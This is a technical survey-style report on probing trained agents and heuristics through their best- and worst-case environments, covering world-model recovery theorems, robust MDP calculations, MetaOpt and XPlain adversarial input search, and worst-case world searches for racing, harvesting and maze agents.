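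The agent can be suboptimal, but for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any policy could achieve. This δ is a relative form of regret. If the best policy succeeds 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how likely a warehouse robot is to pick up a box when it closes its gripper at a certain shelf. The evaluator gives the robot a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways. Both require ten grip attempts, with the robot returning to the shelf after each one. One way works if at most r grips succeed, and the other works if more than r do. The robot's first action commits it to one way, so it should choose the one more likely to work. If the true probability of a successful grip is 0.3, the probabilities are as follows.

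| r | Probability of at most r successes | Probability of more than r successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than r |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than r |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most r |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most r |

An optimal robot switches when r rises to 3, the median number of successes. Only grip probabilities between about 0.26 and 0.35 have this median, so the unknown probability must lie in that range. With 100 attempts, the robot switches at r = 30, which narrows the range to between 0.296 and 0.306.

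An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.4, it could already choose "at most r" at r = 2, because 0.38 is more than 60% of 0.62. It could not do so at r = 1, where the difference is too large. In general, if P is the true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3, n = 200 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.05. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may do ten times worse than the best policy, needs a depth of about 2,000 for a similar guarantee. For a rare event with P = 0.001, the bound at n = 200 and δ = 0.1 is more than three times P, so a capable agent may know almost nothing about such events.

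The guarantee does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. To make a given state as likely as possible on the next step, an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy, even when optimal, gives no useful bound on any transition probability.

One experiment tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents were trained on records of random behaviour, and longer records produced agents that could handle deeper goals. The average error of the recovered model fell roughly as one over the square root of the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average δ to 0.04. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem, which needs a limit on the worst case, gave no guarantee for any of them. The procedure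 still worked, which suggests that good average performance can be enough, at least in a small environment that the agent sees fully.

### True dynamics and subjective beliefs

Richens and colleagues stress that they aim to recover the environment's true dynamics, not the agent's subjective model. The regret bound makes this possible because an agent that succeeds nearly as often as the best policy must choose as if it had roughly the right probabilities, however it works internally.

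They also describe a version for subjective beliefs, which assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, though that model may be wrong. The questions, calculation and error bound stay the same, but the result is now the agent's model. If a robot switches at r = 6 when the true median is 3, an evaluator can conclude that it acts as if its grip were about twice as reliable as it is. But this assumes that the robot is consistent, and a robot that misunderstood the goal might also switch at 6.

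The evaluator can partly check whether the robot's choices are consistent. If the robot's choice flips back and forth as r increases, and the flips occur where the two probabilities should be far apart, no single grip probability explains its behaviour. The evaluator can also use the recovered model to predict the robot's choices for goals not used to recover it. Failed predictions would be evidence that the robot doesn't act on one model of its environment.

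The two theorems also differ in what they reveal about causes. If a state consists of two variables that change together, the transition probabilities usually don't show which one influences the other. An agent can reach all its goals without knowing this, but must know it to cope with arbitrary interventions. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

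### Randomness, hidden states and internal values

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption for agents with δ below one half. The limit makes sense because a robot that tosses a coin to choose between "at most r" and "more than r" succeeds half the time whatever its grip probability, so its choices reveal nothing about that probability. Such a robot's δ never exceeds one half. Below the limit, an agent has to favour an option that is much likelier than the other, and the error still falls as one over the square root of the depth.

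*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case limit with a limit on average relative regret, which is closer to what the 20-state experiment measured. The proof treats each paired goal as a bet. If one side wins with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25, an agent that always takes the worse side has a relative regret of two-thirds, so an agent with a relative regret of 0.04 on this bet can choose the worse side at most 6% of the time. An agent with low average regret must therefore usually choose the better side when it is clearly more likely to win, and the evaluator can estimate the transition probability from how often the agent picks each side.

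Hidden states are a more serious difficulty. The corridor agent, for example, can't see where the goal is. Nayebi explains that different hidden dynamics can look the same to the agent, so good performance cannot show which is real. But if two histories lead to clearly different predictions about what the agent will see next, an agent that bets well on those predictions must distinguish the histories in its memory. Cifuentes also extends the original theorem to partially observable environments, but Nayebi classes that result as one about fully observed goals.

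*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) uses the Q-values that many agents learn, instead of their choices. A Q-value estimates the discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. It should equal the average worth of the states the action might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an action leads to one of two states, worth 10 and 4 to the agent, and the agent values the action at 6. The agent is valuing the action as if the better state had a probability of one-third, since 10 × 1/3 + 4 × 2/3 = 6. With three possible next states, one such equation has many solutions, but Q-values for a second goal provide another equation. In a finite environment with random transitions, Q-values for as many suitable goals as there are states are enough to recover every transition probability.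 If the transitions are deterministic, one goal is almost always enough.

Letcher and colleagues developed P-learning, which adjusts a candidate model until it fits the Q-values. They trained a simulated two-jointed robot arm to move its fingertip to four positions, then extracted a model of how the arm moves. The Q-values had an error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were close to optimal on new goals, including reaching a certain rotation speed, which the agent had never been rewarded for.

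They also extracted models from two agents in MountainCar, a standard task in which a car has to climb out of a valley. One agent had trained on goals about position and the other on goals about velocity. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Their common error could come from a false belief that both agents hold, but it could also come from the training method or the extraction method, which were the same for both. P-learning can also introduce error when there are too few goals to determine the model, because the undetermined parts then depend on the evaluator's initial guess.

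### Fitting a false model to behaviour

Inverse rational control is a neuroscience method for finding out what an animal or other agent wrongly assumes. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) describe the behaviour it looks for as "rational but not optimal". The agent makes the best choices according to its own model of the world, but that model may be wrong.

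The researcher defines a family of models whose parameters describe the agent's costs, rewards and assumptions about the world. For each setting of the parameters, the researcher computes how a nearly rational agent would act on what it observes. The estimate is the setting that makes the agent's recorded actions most probable.

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, tried this on a simulated animal that looked for food in two boxes. Food appeared and disappeared at random, and coloured lights gave unreliable clues about where it was. The animal could wait, walk between the boxes, or press a button to open one, and walking and pressing reduced its reward. Wu and colleagues gave the animal false assumptions. In the first box, food appeared with probability 0.15 per time step and disappeared with probability 0.05, but the animal assumed 0.2 and 0.1.

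The method used 5,000 time steps of behaviour to estimate the simulated animal's assumptions and costs, and the estimates were close to the true values. Wu and colleagues then built a second simulated animal with the estimated values. It chose each action about as often as the first, divided its time similarly between the locations and waited for similar periods between button presses.

The guarantee in the world-model theorems depends on the agent's competence, while inverse rational control relies on the researcher's description of the task. An animal that rarely opens a box may think food is scarce or may dislike pressing the button. Inverse rational control can separate these explanations if they predict different timing, partly because it allows only a few fixed costs and rewards. If it also allowed food to be worth more to the animal in one box than in the other, it could become impossible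 to tell beliefs from values, as in the corridor example.

The test also favoured the method because Wu and colleagues generated the behaviour from the same family of models that they fitted to it. A real animal's true model might lie outside that family, and the method would still return the best-fitting member. Kwon and colleagues make the method more realistic by allowing continuous movement and treating the animal's noisy perceptions as hidden from the researcher. They also validate it on simulated agents, because researchers can compare the inferred model with the true one only in simulation.

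### A case where the prior is known

Meta-training lets researchers study agents whose prior is known even though nobody programmed it into them. In each run, the agent faces a new task drawn from a fixed distribution. It has a memory but isn't told which task it faces. Training adjusts the agent's network to do well on average over these tasks. Afterwards the network stays fixed, and the agent adapts to each new task only through its memory. The policy with the best possible average performance is the Bayes-optimal policy whose prior is the training distribution.

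Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether meta-training produces Bayes-optimal behaviour. They used prediction tasks and slot-machine problems simple enough that the Bayes-optimal behaviour can be calculated. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents, and their internal states corresponded closely enough that each could approximately simulate the other.

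In a coin-prediction task, a predictor's prior affects its predictions. If the training coins have biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, a Bayes-optimal predictor that has seen three heads in four flips gives heads a probability of 4/6, or 0.67. If most training coins are close to fair, the probability should be nearer to one half. For example, it is 13/24, or 0.54, when the biases follow the bell-shaped distribution Beta(10, 10). Two predictors can therefore respond differently to the same four flips, and the difference shows what each expected beforehand.

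Later researchers have examined how far this depends on the training method and on reaching the optimum. Letcher and colleagues cite Fellows and others, who showed that Bayesian methods without an explicit model of the environment can also learn Bayes-optimal policies. They infer that such methods implicitly encode probabilities for different possible dynamics. Nayebi adds that the memory of an agent that isn't exactly optimal still tracks important distinctions between histories, as long as the agent's average regret on suitable tests is low.

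The main limitation for an evaluator is that training rewards good behaviour only on tasks that come up. A network that matches the Bayes-optimal predictor on ordinary coins may behave differently after a sequence of flips that was very rare in training. A search for worst environments tends to lead to such cases. If the network fails there, the cause may be its training prior, or the network may have stopped behaving like a Bayesian with that prior.

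### What questioning an agent requires

A search for an agent's best and worst environments works even if the agent is incompetent, inconsistent or not trying to get a high score. To recover the agent's model of the world, however, the evaluator must know what the agent values, or fit those values within a restricted family of candidates, and must have reason to think that the agent pursues them well, at least given its own beliefs.

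The two world-model theorems also require an agent that can take a new goal or a description of an intervention as input and respond sensibly to it. The goals can be unusual. For example, few robots have been trained to fail at least seven grips out of ten, so a poor response to that goal may show only that it was unfamiliar.

The number of questions grows quickly too. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 attempts for each, r can take 51 values, so trying them all takes about 100,000 questions. If the agent switches only once as r increases, the evaluator can halve the remaining range with each question and needs only about 12,000.

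Many agents cannot be questioned this way. A driving program trained on one fixed reward has no input for new goals, so an evaluator cannot get it to bet on how often its brakes will fail on ice. The evaluator can still search for the icy road on which the program drives worst.

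## Exact calculation for small models and known algorithms

If the model of an environment is small enough, an evaluator can calculate the agent's worst return instead of searching for it by trial and error. The model consists of a finite list of states and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. The evaluator knows these probabilities only within limits. All the probabilities within those limits form the uncertainty set, which serves as the environment class. Robust policy evaluation means computing the lowest expected return a fixed policy can have in this set.

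Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, treats the calculation as a decision problem for an imaginary opponent, usually called nature. The agent's policy becomes part of the rules of the game. In each state, nature's "action" is a choice of transition probabilities from the uncertainty set, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Methods for finding a good policy can then find a bad environment. If v(s) is the agent's worst expected return from state s, it satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that follow it:

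v(s) = min over P of Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

Here r is the reward and γ the discount factor. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the best environment.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as a process keeps running. After each step, the process continues with probability p and otherwise stops for good. The discount factor is 0.9, and p lies between 0.8 and 0.95. The agent's value v satisfies v = 1 + 0.9 × p × v, so v = 1/(1 − 0.9p). The worst environment has p = 0.8 and gives a value of about 3.57, while the best has p = 0.95 and gives about 6.90. If every p in the range is equally likely, the average value is about 4.87.

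In larger models, one can solve the equation by repeatedly applying its right-hand side to an initial guess. Starting from 0 gives 1, then 1.72, then 2.24, and after 20 rounds the result is within about 0.005 of the true minimum.

The agent in this example makes no choices, so we learn nothing about it from its worst and best environments, as with the worlds N and F in the corridor example. Suppose it could take a payment of 5 at the start and leave. Regret is then highest at p = 0.8 for an agent that stays (1.43) and at p = 0.95 for an agent that leaves (1.90).

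### Rectangular uncertainty sets

The Bellman equation minimises over the environment's possible settings in each state separately. This is valid only if the setting chosen in one state does not restrict the choices in others, a property called rectangularity. In a stronger version, the setting can also be chosen separately for each action. With 100 states and two possible settings in each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ environments, but rectangularity means each round of the calculation only has to compare two settings per state.

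In reality, one physical quantity often affects many states. Suppose a robot has to push a box across a floor and then climb a ramp made of the same material. A slippery surface makes pushing easy and climbing hard. The robot succeeds at pushing with probability p and at climbing with probability 1 − p, where p is between 0.2 and 0.8. It gets a reward of 1 if it does both.

| What nature may choose | Worst chance of success | Best chance of success |
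|---|---|---|
| One p for both floor and ramp | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| A separate p for each | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The second row shows the rectangular calculation. Its worst environment has a sticky floor and a slippery ramp, which no single value of p produces. The result, 0.04, is still a valid lower bound on the robot's true chance of success, because the rectangular set contains all the real environments. But the sticky floor and slippery ramp cannot occur together, so an evaluator would be wrong to criticise the robot for neglecting that situation.

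Grand-Clément discusses some compromises. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, nature may depart from a standard model at most k times in a run. If the standard value is p = 0.5 and k = 1, the robot's worst chance of success is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Another compromise, r-rectangularity, builds all the transition probabilities from a small number of shared factors, and nature chooses each factor separately. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) gives an algorithm for evaluating policies in this model. But Grand-Clément proves that if rewards don't depend on the next state, a policy's worst return with shared factors is the same as if nature could choose separately for every state and action.

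Without such structure the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for all large instances would also give fast methods for many problems that have no known ones. Grand-Clément shows this with a map of one-way roads between n towns. An agent with no choices starts in one town and receives 1 whenever it is there. Nature sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1, just as those of the roads out of it do. This constraint links the towns, so the set of allowed probabilities is not rectangular. The constraint also ensures that the agent needs at most n steps on average to return to its starting town.

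The agent's return therefore cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), which is about 2.44 for five towns and γ = 0.9. It falls that low only if nature can send the agent on a tour through every town exactly once. Computing the worst return would thus show whether such a tour exists, and deciding that is NP-hard. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) notes that computing the worst return remains hard when the uncertainty set is a convex polyhedron. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating it is NP-hard in general.

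These results are about large models with many linked parameters. For the robot on the ramp, an evaluator can compute the return at a few hundred values of p.

### Agents with memory, and regret

The standard calculation assumes that the agent's action depends only on the current state, so an agent with a memory needs more care. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors, one of which always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. It picks its first door by tossing a coin, then always uses the door it knows to be right. With γ = 0.9, its expected return is about 4.29, whichever door is right.

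To apply the Bellman equation, the evaluator must include the agent's memory in the state. If the uncertainty set is rectangular over these enlarged states, nature can move the reward depending on what the agent remembers. It puts the reward behind the other door as soon as the agent has learned anything, and the agent's return drops to 0.45. This return measures how the agent does against an opponent that reads its memory, rather than with a fixed pair of doors.

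This problem does not arise for agents without memory. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, use an older result showing that if the set is rectangular and the policy depends only on the current state, changing the probabilities during a run cannot make the worst case any worse. They also warn that policies trained against rectangular sets tend to be very conservative.

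Some details of a calculated worst environment are arbitrary. Changing the probabilities in states that the agent never reaches doesn't affect the return, so there may be many equally bad environments. An evaluator should only interpret features that all of them share.

Regret is harder to calculate than return, even with a rectangular set. The gap between an agent and a reference policy is largest in a single environment that is bad for the agent but good for the reference policy. The two policies may visit the same state at different rates, so the best setting for that state depends on the settings chosen for other states, and minimising state by state no longer works.

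### The adversary behind a regularised policy

Nature can also change the rewards while keeping the transitions fixed. One can then sometimes determine the worst change directly from the policy.

Many training methods add a penalty, or regulariser, that keeps the policy π close to a default policy π₀, such as choosing uniformly at random. For a single decision, the agent maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − (1/β) Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

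The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π is from π₀. A larger β weakens the penalty. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that the penalized problem is equivalent to a game without a penalty, in which an adversary alters the rewards.

The adversary subtracts an amount Δr(a) from the reward of each action, and large reductions cost it something. It chooses the amounts that minimise

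Σ π(a) [r(a) − Δr(a)] + (1/β) [Σ π₀(a) exp(β Δr(a)) − 1].

Setting the derivative with respect to Δr(a) to zero gives π(a) = π₀(a) exp(β Δr(a)), and therefore

Δr(a) = (1/β) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

With these amounts, the adversary's cost is zero because the probabilities π(a) add up to 1, and the remaining terms are exactly the agent's original objective with its penalty. The agent that maximises its penalised reward therefore also does the best it can against this adversary.

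With two actions, β = 1, a uniform default policy and π = (0.8, 0.2), Δr is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47, for the first action and log(0.2/0.5), or about −0.92, for the second. The adversary therefore lowers the reward for the agent's preferred action by about 0.47 and raises the reward for the other by about 0.92.

If the true rewards are 1.39 and 0, the policy (0.8, 0.2) is the best regularised policy, and both altered rewards are 0.92, so the agent has no reason to prefer either action. This resembles the ties in worst-case regret under a least favourable prior. An evaluator can test whether a policy is optimal by checking whether the altered rewards are equal. If the true rewards were 1 and 0, the altered rewards would be 0.53 and 0.92, and the evaluator could conclude that the policy is not optimal for this objective. The best policy would choose the first action 73% of the time. Brekelmans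 and colleagues use the same condition to certify policies in a small grid world with many steps, where the comparison also includes rewards from later steps.

The policy also guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.92, the value of its penalised objective, under every reward change that carries no penalty for the adversary. Under the uniform default policy, such changes satisfy exp(Δr₁) + exp(Δr₂) ≤ 2, so the adversary cannot lower either reward by more than log 2, about 0.69. An adversary that could lower both rewards by 0.5 would break the guarantee.

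The formula gives an answer for any policy that takes every action with nonzero probability, even a hard-coded one, so 0.47 and −0.92 should not be read as the agent's expectations about its rewards. They also depend on β, which the evaluator cannot determine from the behaviour. With β = 2, they would be half as large. If the developer's records show that training used this penalty and this β, the calculation describes which reward changes the policy hedges against. It does not cover changes in how the environment responds to actions.

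### Finding where one algorithm beats another

Researchers can check an interpretation of best and worst cases more easily if they already know how the system works. Search algorithms are a convenient example because their code is short and public.

*Evolving Problems to Learn About Particle Swarm Optimizers and Other Search Algorithms* (Langdon and Poli, 2007) uses genetic programming to evolve test problems. Each problem is a formula that defines a landscape in which an algorithm has to find the best point. Genetic programming recombines and mutates the most successful formulas, and here a formula counted as successful if one algorithm did much better on it than another. One of the algorithms was a particle swarm, a group of candidate solutions that move around and are drawn towards the best points found so far. Langdon and Poli ran the comparisons in both directions, so they obtained some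 landscapes that favour the swarm and others that favour its rivals. Some of the landscapes that favour the rivals were deceptive, meaning that they led the swarm away from the best point.

Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023) replace this trial and error with a calculation in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*. Their system, MetaOpt, takes a heuristic (a fast method that gives approximate solutions) and looks for the input that produces the largest performance gap between it and the optimal method. In this report's terms, the heuristic is the fixed policy, the input is the environment and the gap is the regret.

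This problem has others nested inside it, because every candidate input has its own optimal solution. Ordinary solvers cannot handle the nesting, so MetaOpt replaces an inner problem, where necessary, with conditions that only its solution satisfies, and then gives the solver one large problem. The user has to supply a mathematical description of the heuristic.

One of the heuristics is demand pinning, which Microsoft uses to route traffic between data centres. It sends every small demand along its shortest path and then routes the large ones optimally through the remaining capacity. Namyar and colleagues illustrate the danger with a five-node network. Node 1 connects to node 3 through node 2, over links with a capacity of 100, and by a longer route through nodes 4 and 5, over links with a capacity of 50. Demands of up to 50 count as small.

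| From → to | Demand | Delivered with pinning | Delivered by the optimal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 | 50 | 50, through node 2 | 50, through nodes 4 and 5 |
| 1 → 2 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 → 3 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 250 | 150 | 250 |

The small demand uses up capacity on two links that the large demands need, while the longer route stays empty.

On a real network layout with 197 nodes, MetaOpt found demands for which pinning delivered less traffic than the optimal method, with a gap equal to 33.9% of the network's total capacity. On a layout with eight nodes, the gap was only 2.29%. Namyar and colleagues also restricted the search to more realistic traffic, in which large demands occur only between nearby nodes. The gap on the large network fell only from 33.9% to 33.4%, although the worst traffic pattern now involved 12% of node pairs instead of 54%.

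The worst inputs all had demands just below the threshold for pinning, between nodes that were far apart. Namyar and colleagues concluded that pinning does badly when small demands occupy many links. They then changed the heuristic to pin a demand only if its endpoints were fewer than a certain number of links apart. With a limit of four links and a low threshold, the largest gap they found was 12.5 times smaller, which is good evidence that they had identified the cause.

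An evaluator might say that pinning acts as if small, long-distance demands rarely compete with large ones. Unusually, the designers' reasons are on record. Microsoft adopted the heuristic because the troublesome demand patterns are less common and because pinning makes the routing problem smaller and faster to solve. The worst inputs are consistent with both reasons, so an evaluator cannot tell from them how much each one mattered.

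MetaOpt can also compare two heuristics, such as SP-PIFO and AIFO, which are approximate methods for sending urgent data packets first. The score counts priority inversions, cases where a packet joins a queue behind less urgent ones. The results below are for sequences of 18 packets.

| Search goal | Inversions with SP-PIFO | Inversions with AIFO |
|---|---|---|
| Make AIFO look worse | 6 | 37 |
| Make SP-PIFO look worse | 24 | 11 |

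Both results make sense given the code. AIFO has one queue and does not sort it, so urgent packets can get stuck. SP-PIFO splits the same space among several smaller queues, and a burst of equally urgent packets can overflow one of them. A reader who saw only one of the rows would think that one method is better overall.

Explanations of how two methods fail separately can mislead people about how well the methods work together. Demand pinning fails on small, distant demands. Another heuristic, POP, splits the demands at random into groups and fails when large demands that share a link land in the same group. Although they fail on different patterns, running both and keeping the better answer reduced the gap by only 6%, because MetaOpt found traffic that contained both patterns.

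The gaps on large networks are lower bounds, since MetaOpt must divide these networks into parts and consider only a few sizes for each demand. Even so, they were 1.7 to 17 times larger than the largest gaps found by random search, hill climbing or simulated annealing, which use only the heuristic's scores.

### From one bad input to its cause

A single worst input can be hard to interpret. *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* (Karimi, Pirelli and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from bin packing, where the task is to fit items into as few equal bins as possible. The first-fit heuristic puts each item into the first bin with enough room. For four items, MetaOpt finds a bad input with sizes of 1%, 49%, 51% and 51% of a bin, in that order. First-fit puts the first two items together. Neither of the others fits with them or with each other, so first-fit needs three bins. Two would be enough,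 with 49% and 51% in one and 1% and 51% in the other.

Sizes of 10%, 45%, 52% and 55% cause the same failure. In both inputs, first-fit combines the two smaller items before the larger ones arrive, and it needs only two bins if the order is reversed. The failure doesn't depend on the tiny item or on 49 and 51 adding up to exactly 100.

XPlain automates part of this reasoning by looking for regions of bad inputs. It starts from one bad input, samples other inputs around it and extends the region in the directions where bad inputs are common. It then fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, to mark the boundary more precisely. A statistical test checks that the gap is larger inside the region than just outside. XPlain then excludes the region and uses MetaOpt to find another bad input, repeating the process until none remains.

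To explain a region, XPlain runs the heuristic and the optimal method on samples from it and records where their decisions differ. With 3,000 samples for demand pinning on a small network, it found that the heuristic sent small demands along one shared shortest path while the optimal method used another route. Karimi and colleagues also describe a component that would find rules that hold beyond a single network, such as that gaps grow with the length of the shortest path, but they had not yet built it.

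Later work uses these tools to improve heuristics automatically. Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, present Robusta. It gives a language model bad inputs from MetaOpt and explanations based on XPlain, then prompts it to write better versions of demand pinning. In the worst case, the new heuristics performed about 28 times better than those from FunSearch, an earlier method that tests programs on random inputs. In a single round of improvement, explanations helped more than bad inputs alone, and they helped most after the language model turned them into short suggestions.

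The 28-fold improvement may be overstated. MetaOpt needs a mathematical description of each heuristic, and language models could not reliably write one for the new heuristics, so the researchers tested them on inputs on which the original had performed badly. A new heuristic may have different weaknesses, which only a fresh search would reveal.

In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) use language models to evolve short programs that generate bad inputs. People then simplify the most promising ones. One target was best-fit, which puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it. The items arrive in random order, and the score is the average number of bins used divided by the smallest possible number. The worst ratio anyone had proved was 1.3, and the new inputs raised it to 1.5.

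An ordinary local search, which makes small random changes to the item sizes, came close with a ratio of 1.478. But its input was a list of 13 apparently unrelated numbers, from 0.003 to 0.54. The evolved program, after people had simplified it, produced six items of size 1/6 and seven of size 1/7. These fit perfectly into two bins if each bin holds only one size. A bin with both sizes can never be exactly full, so a single mixed bin means a third is needed. Best-fit avoids mixing only if all the items of one size arrive first, which happens in 2 of the 1,716 possible orders.

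## Searching simulated worlds for a trained agent's best and worst

Namyar and colleagues could write demand pinning as a set of equations because the rule is short. A neural network that drives a simulated car is far harder to describe this way, and so is the simulator. The evaluator can still run the agent in one world after another, using the scores to choose the next one.

### The search loop

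The evaluator first needs a way to describe each world by a list of numbers. The search then repeats four steps:

1. propose some lists of numbers
2. turn each list into a world, repairing any that break the simulator's rules
3. run the fixed agent in each world several times and average its score
4. use the scores to propose new lists

The search depends heavily on which numbers describe a world. A racetrack drawn as a 64 × 64 image has 4,096 pixels, and almost every setting of those pixels is noise. Everett and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder on 10,000 worlds made by a hand-written generator. One neural network, the encoder, compresses a picture of a world into ten numbers, and another, the decoder, rebuilds the picture from them. After training, the decoder turns almost any ten numbers into something that looks like one of the generator's worlds, so the search has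 only ten numbers to adjust.

A decoded world may still be unusable, for instance if the track has a gap. In their racing task, Everett and colleagues replace each decoded track with the most similar track from the generator. In their harvesting task, they adjust each decoded world so that all worlds contain the same number of resources. These repairs also narrow the environment class, because every bad racetrack must be one the generator can produce, and a harvesting world can't be bad simply because it has fewer resources.

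Because of the repairs, a small change to the ten numbers may leave the track unchanged or replace it with a different one, so the score jumps instead of changing smoothly. Evaluators therefore have no reliable gradient to follow and use black-box optimisers, which work from the scores alone.

One of these is an evolution strategy called CMA-ES. It draws a batch of lists from a bell-shaped distribution, tests them, and moves the centre of the distribution towards the lists that did best. It also reshapes the distribution, so if the best lists lie in a similar direction from the centre, the next batch spreads out further in that direction. Everett and colleagues use batches of 21 and run the agent eight times in each world, so each round takes 168 runs.

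Bayesian optimisation uses more computation to choose each world, so it needs fewer runs. It fits a statistical model to the worlds tested so far and uses it to predict a score, with an uncertainty, for every untested world. Suppose the model predicts a return of 0.4 ± 0.05 on one track and 0.6 ± 0.2 on another. A common rule for finding low scores subtracts twice the uncertainty from each prediction, which gives 0.3 and 0.2. The search tries the second track next, even though its predicted return is higher, because that prediction is more uncertain.

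When Everett and colleagues compared the two methods on racetracks, the evolution strategy found more of the very worst tracks. Bayesian optimisation also found many bad tracks and used a fifth as many samples, so it is the better choice when each run takes a lot of time or compute.

Neither method can show that it has found the worst world in the class. The lowest return found is, apart from noise in the scores, only an upper limit on the true minimum, so a search may find nothing alarming simply because it is weak. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, describe a similar problem in image recognition, where many models that seemed robust to weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy under stronger ones.

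### Racing and harvesting in both directions

The experiment by Everett and colleagues is the clearest example of searching for both extremes. In the racing task, a single agent must complete a loop as fast as possible. It loses 0.2 reward per step, gains reward in proportion to its speed along the track, and loses 300 if it leaves the track, which also ends the run. It sees only the area around it.

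In the harvesting task, four agents each receive a reward of 1 for every resource they collect. A harvested resource grows back faster if there are others nearby, so the group collects more in the long run by leaving some untouched. The score is the group's total reward.

The agents trained on random worlds for 10,000 episodes of racing or 5,000 episodes of harvesting. Everett and colleagues then held the agents fixed, tested them on 1,000 random worlds, and searched for the worlds with the lowest and highest rewards. The rewards in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1.

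| Task | Worst found | Random average | Best found | What the worst world looks like | What the best world looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.99 | Many sharp, unexpected corners | A simple, roughly rectangular loop |
| Harvesting | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.92 | Resources spread far apart | Resources close together, no walls |

The average reward is especially misleading for the racing agent, which earned a high reward on the vast majority of random tracks but crashed consistently on the worst track.

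The worst track suggests that the agent drives as if corners will be gentle. This is plausible, because the agent can't see far ahead and must choose its speed into a bend before it sees what comes next. But a track full of sharp corners would slow down any driver, so part of the drop from 0.87 to 0.13 may be due to the track.

In a second experiment, Everett and colleagues collected tracks on which the agent crashed more than half the time, trained new agents on those tracks alone, and tested them on ordinary random tracks. The new agents drove more slowly and crashed in 4% of runs instead of 11%, but their average reward was 5% lower. So a more cautious policy was possible, and the original agent's speed contributed to its crashes.

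However, the original agent also earned more on ordinary tracks like those it had trained on. It may drive fast because it accurately expects sharp corners to be rare and its reward makes speed worth an occasional crash. Like the left-first agent in the corridors, it could be Bayes-optimal and still do terribly in an unusual world. We can't tell from its worst track whether the agent has underestimated how common sharp corners are.

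We learn even less about the agents from the worst harvesting world. The search could not reduce the number of resources, so it spread them out, which removed the bonus they get for growing near each other. Any group of agents, even one that cooperated perfectly, would do worse without that bonus. The agents' score of 0.05 would be excellent if the best possible group could score only 0.06 in this world, but if that group could score 0.5, the agents are making serious mistakes. Everett and colleagues searched for low reward, which does not distinguish these cases.

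The best worlds have the same problem. A rectangular track has few places to crash, and clustered resources regrow quickly for every agent. These worlds resemble world F in the corridor example.

The search can also use scores other than reward. In another version of the harvesting task, one agent could fire a beam that removed others from the game for 25 steps. Everett and colleagues searched for worlds in which it removed nobody, and mostly found worlds where walls separated it from the rest. New agents trained only in such worlds were much more peaceful when tested in ordinary ones, and the average time agents spent out of the game fell from 0.51 to 0.05 on a normalised scale.

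Everett and colleagues suggest that the armed agent was peaceful because it never learned to associate the beam with a higher reward. This is a simpler explanation than a preference for sharing, which an evaluator who saw only the peaceful agents' behaviour might infer. The peaceful behaviour also reduced the group's total harvest.

### Simple mazes that defeat capable agents

A failure is easier to attribute to the agent when the world is obviously easy. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view. Such agents had recently matched human performance on average. Ruderman and colleagues searched over wall layouts and found mazes where the agents failed to reach the goal, and some of these mazes were surprisingly simple.

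Kohli and colleagues describe the same result in more detail. Random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high probability of failure. In the mazes the search found, the agents kept failing even after the researchers removed many of the walls.

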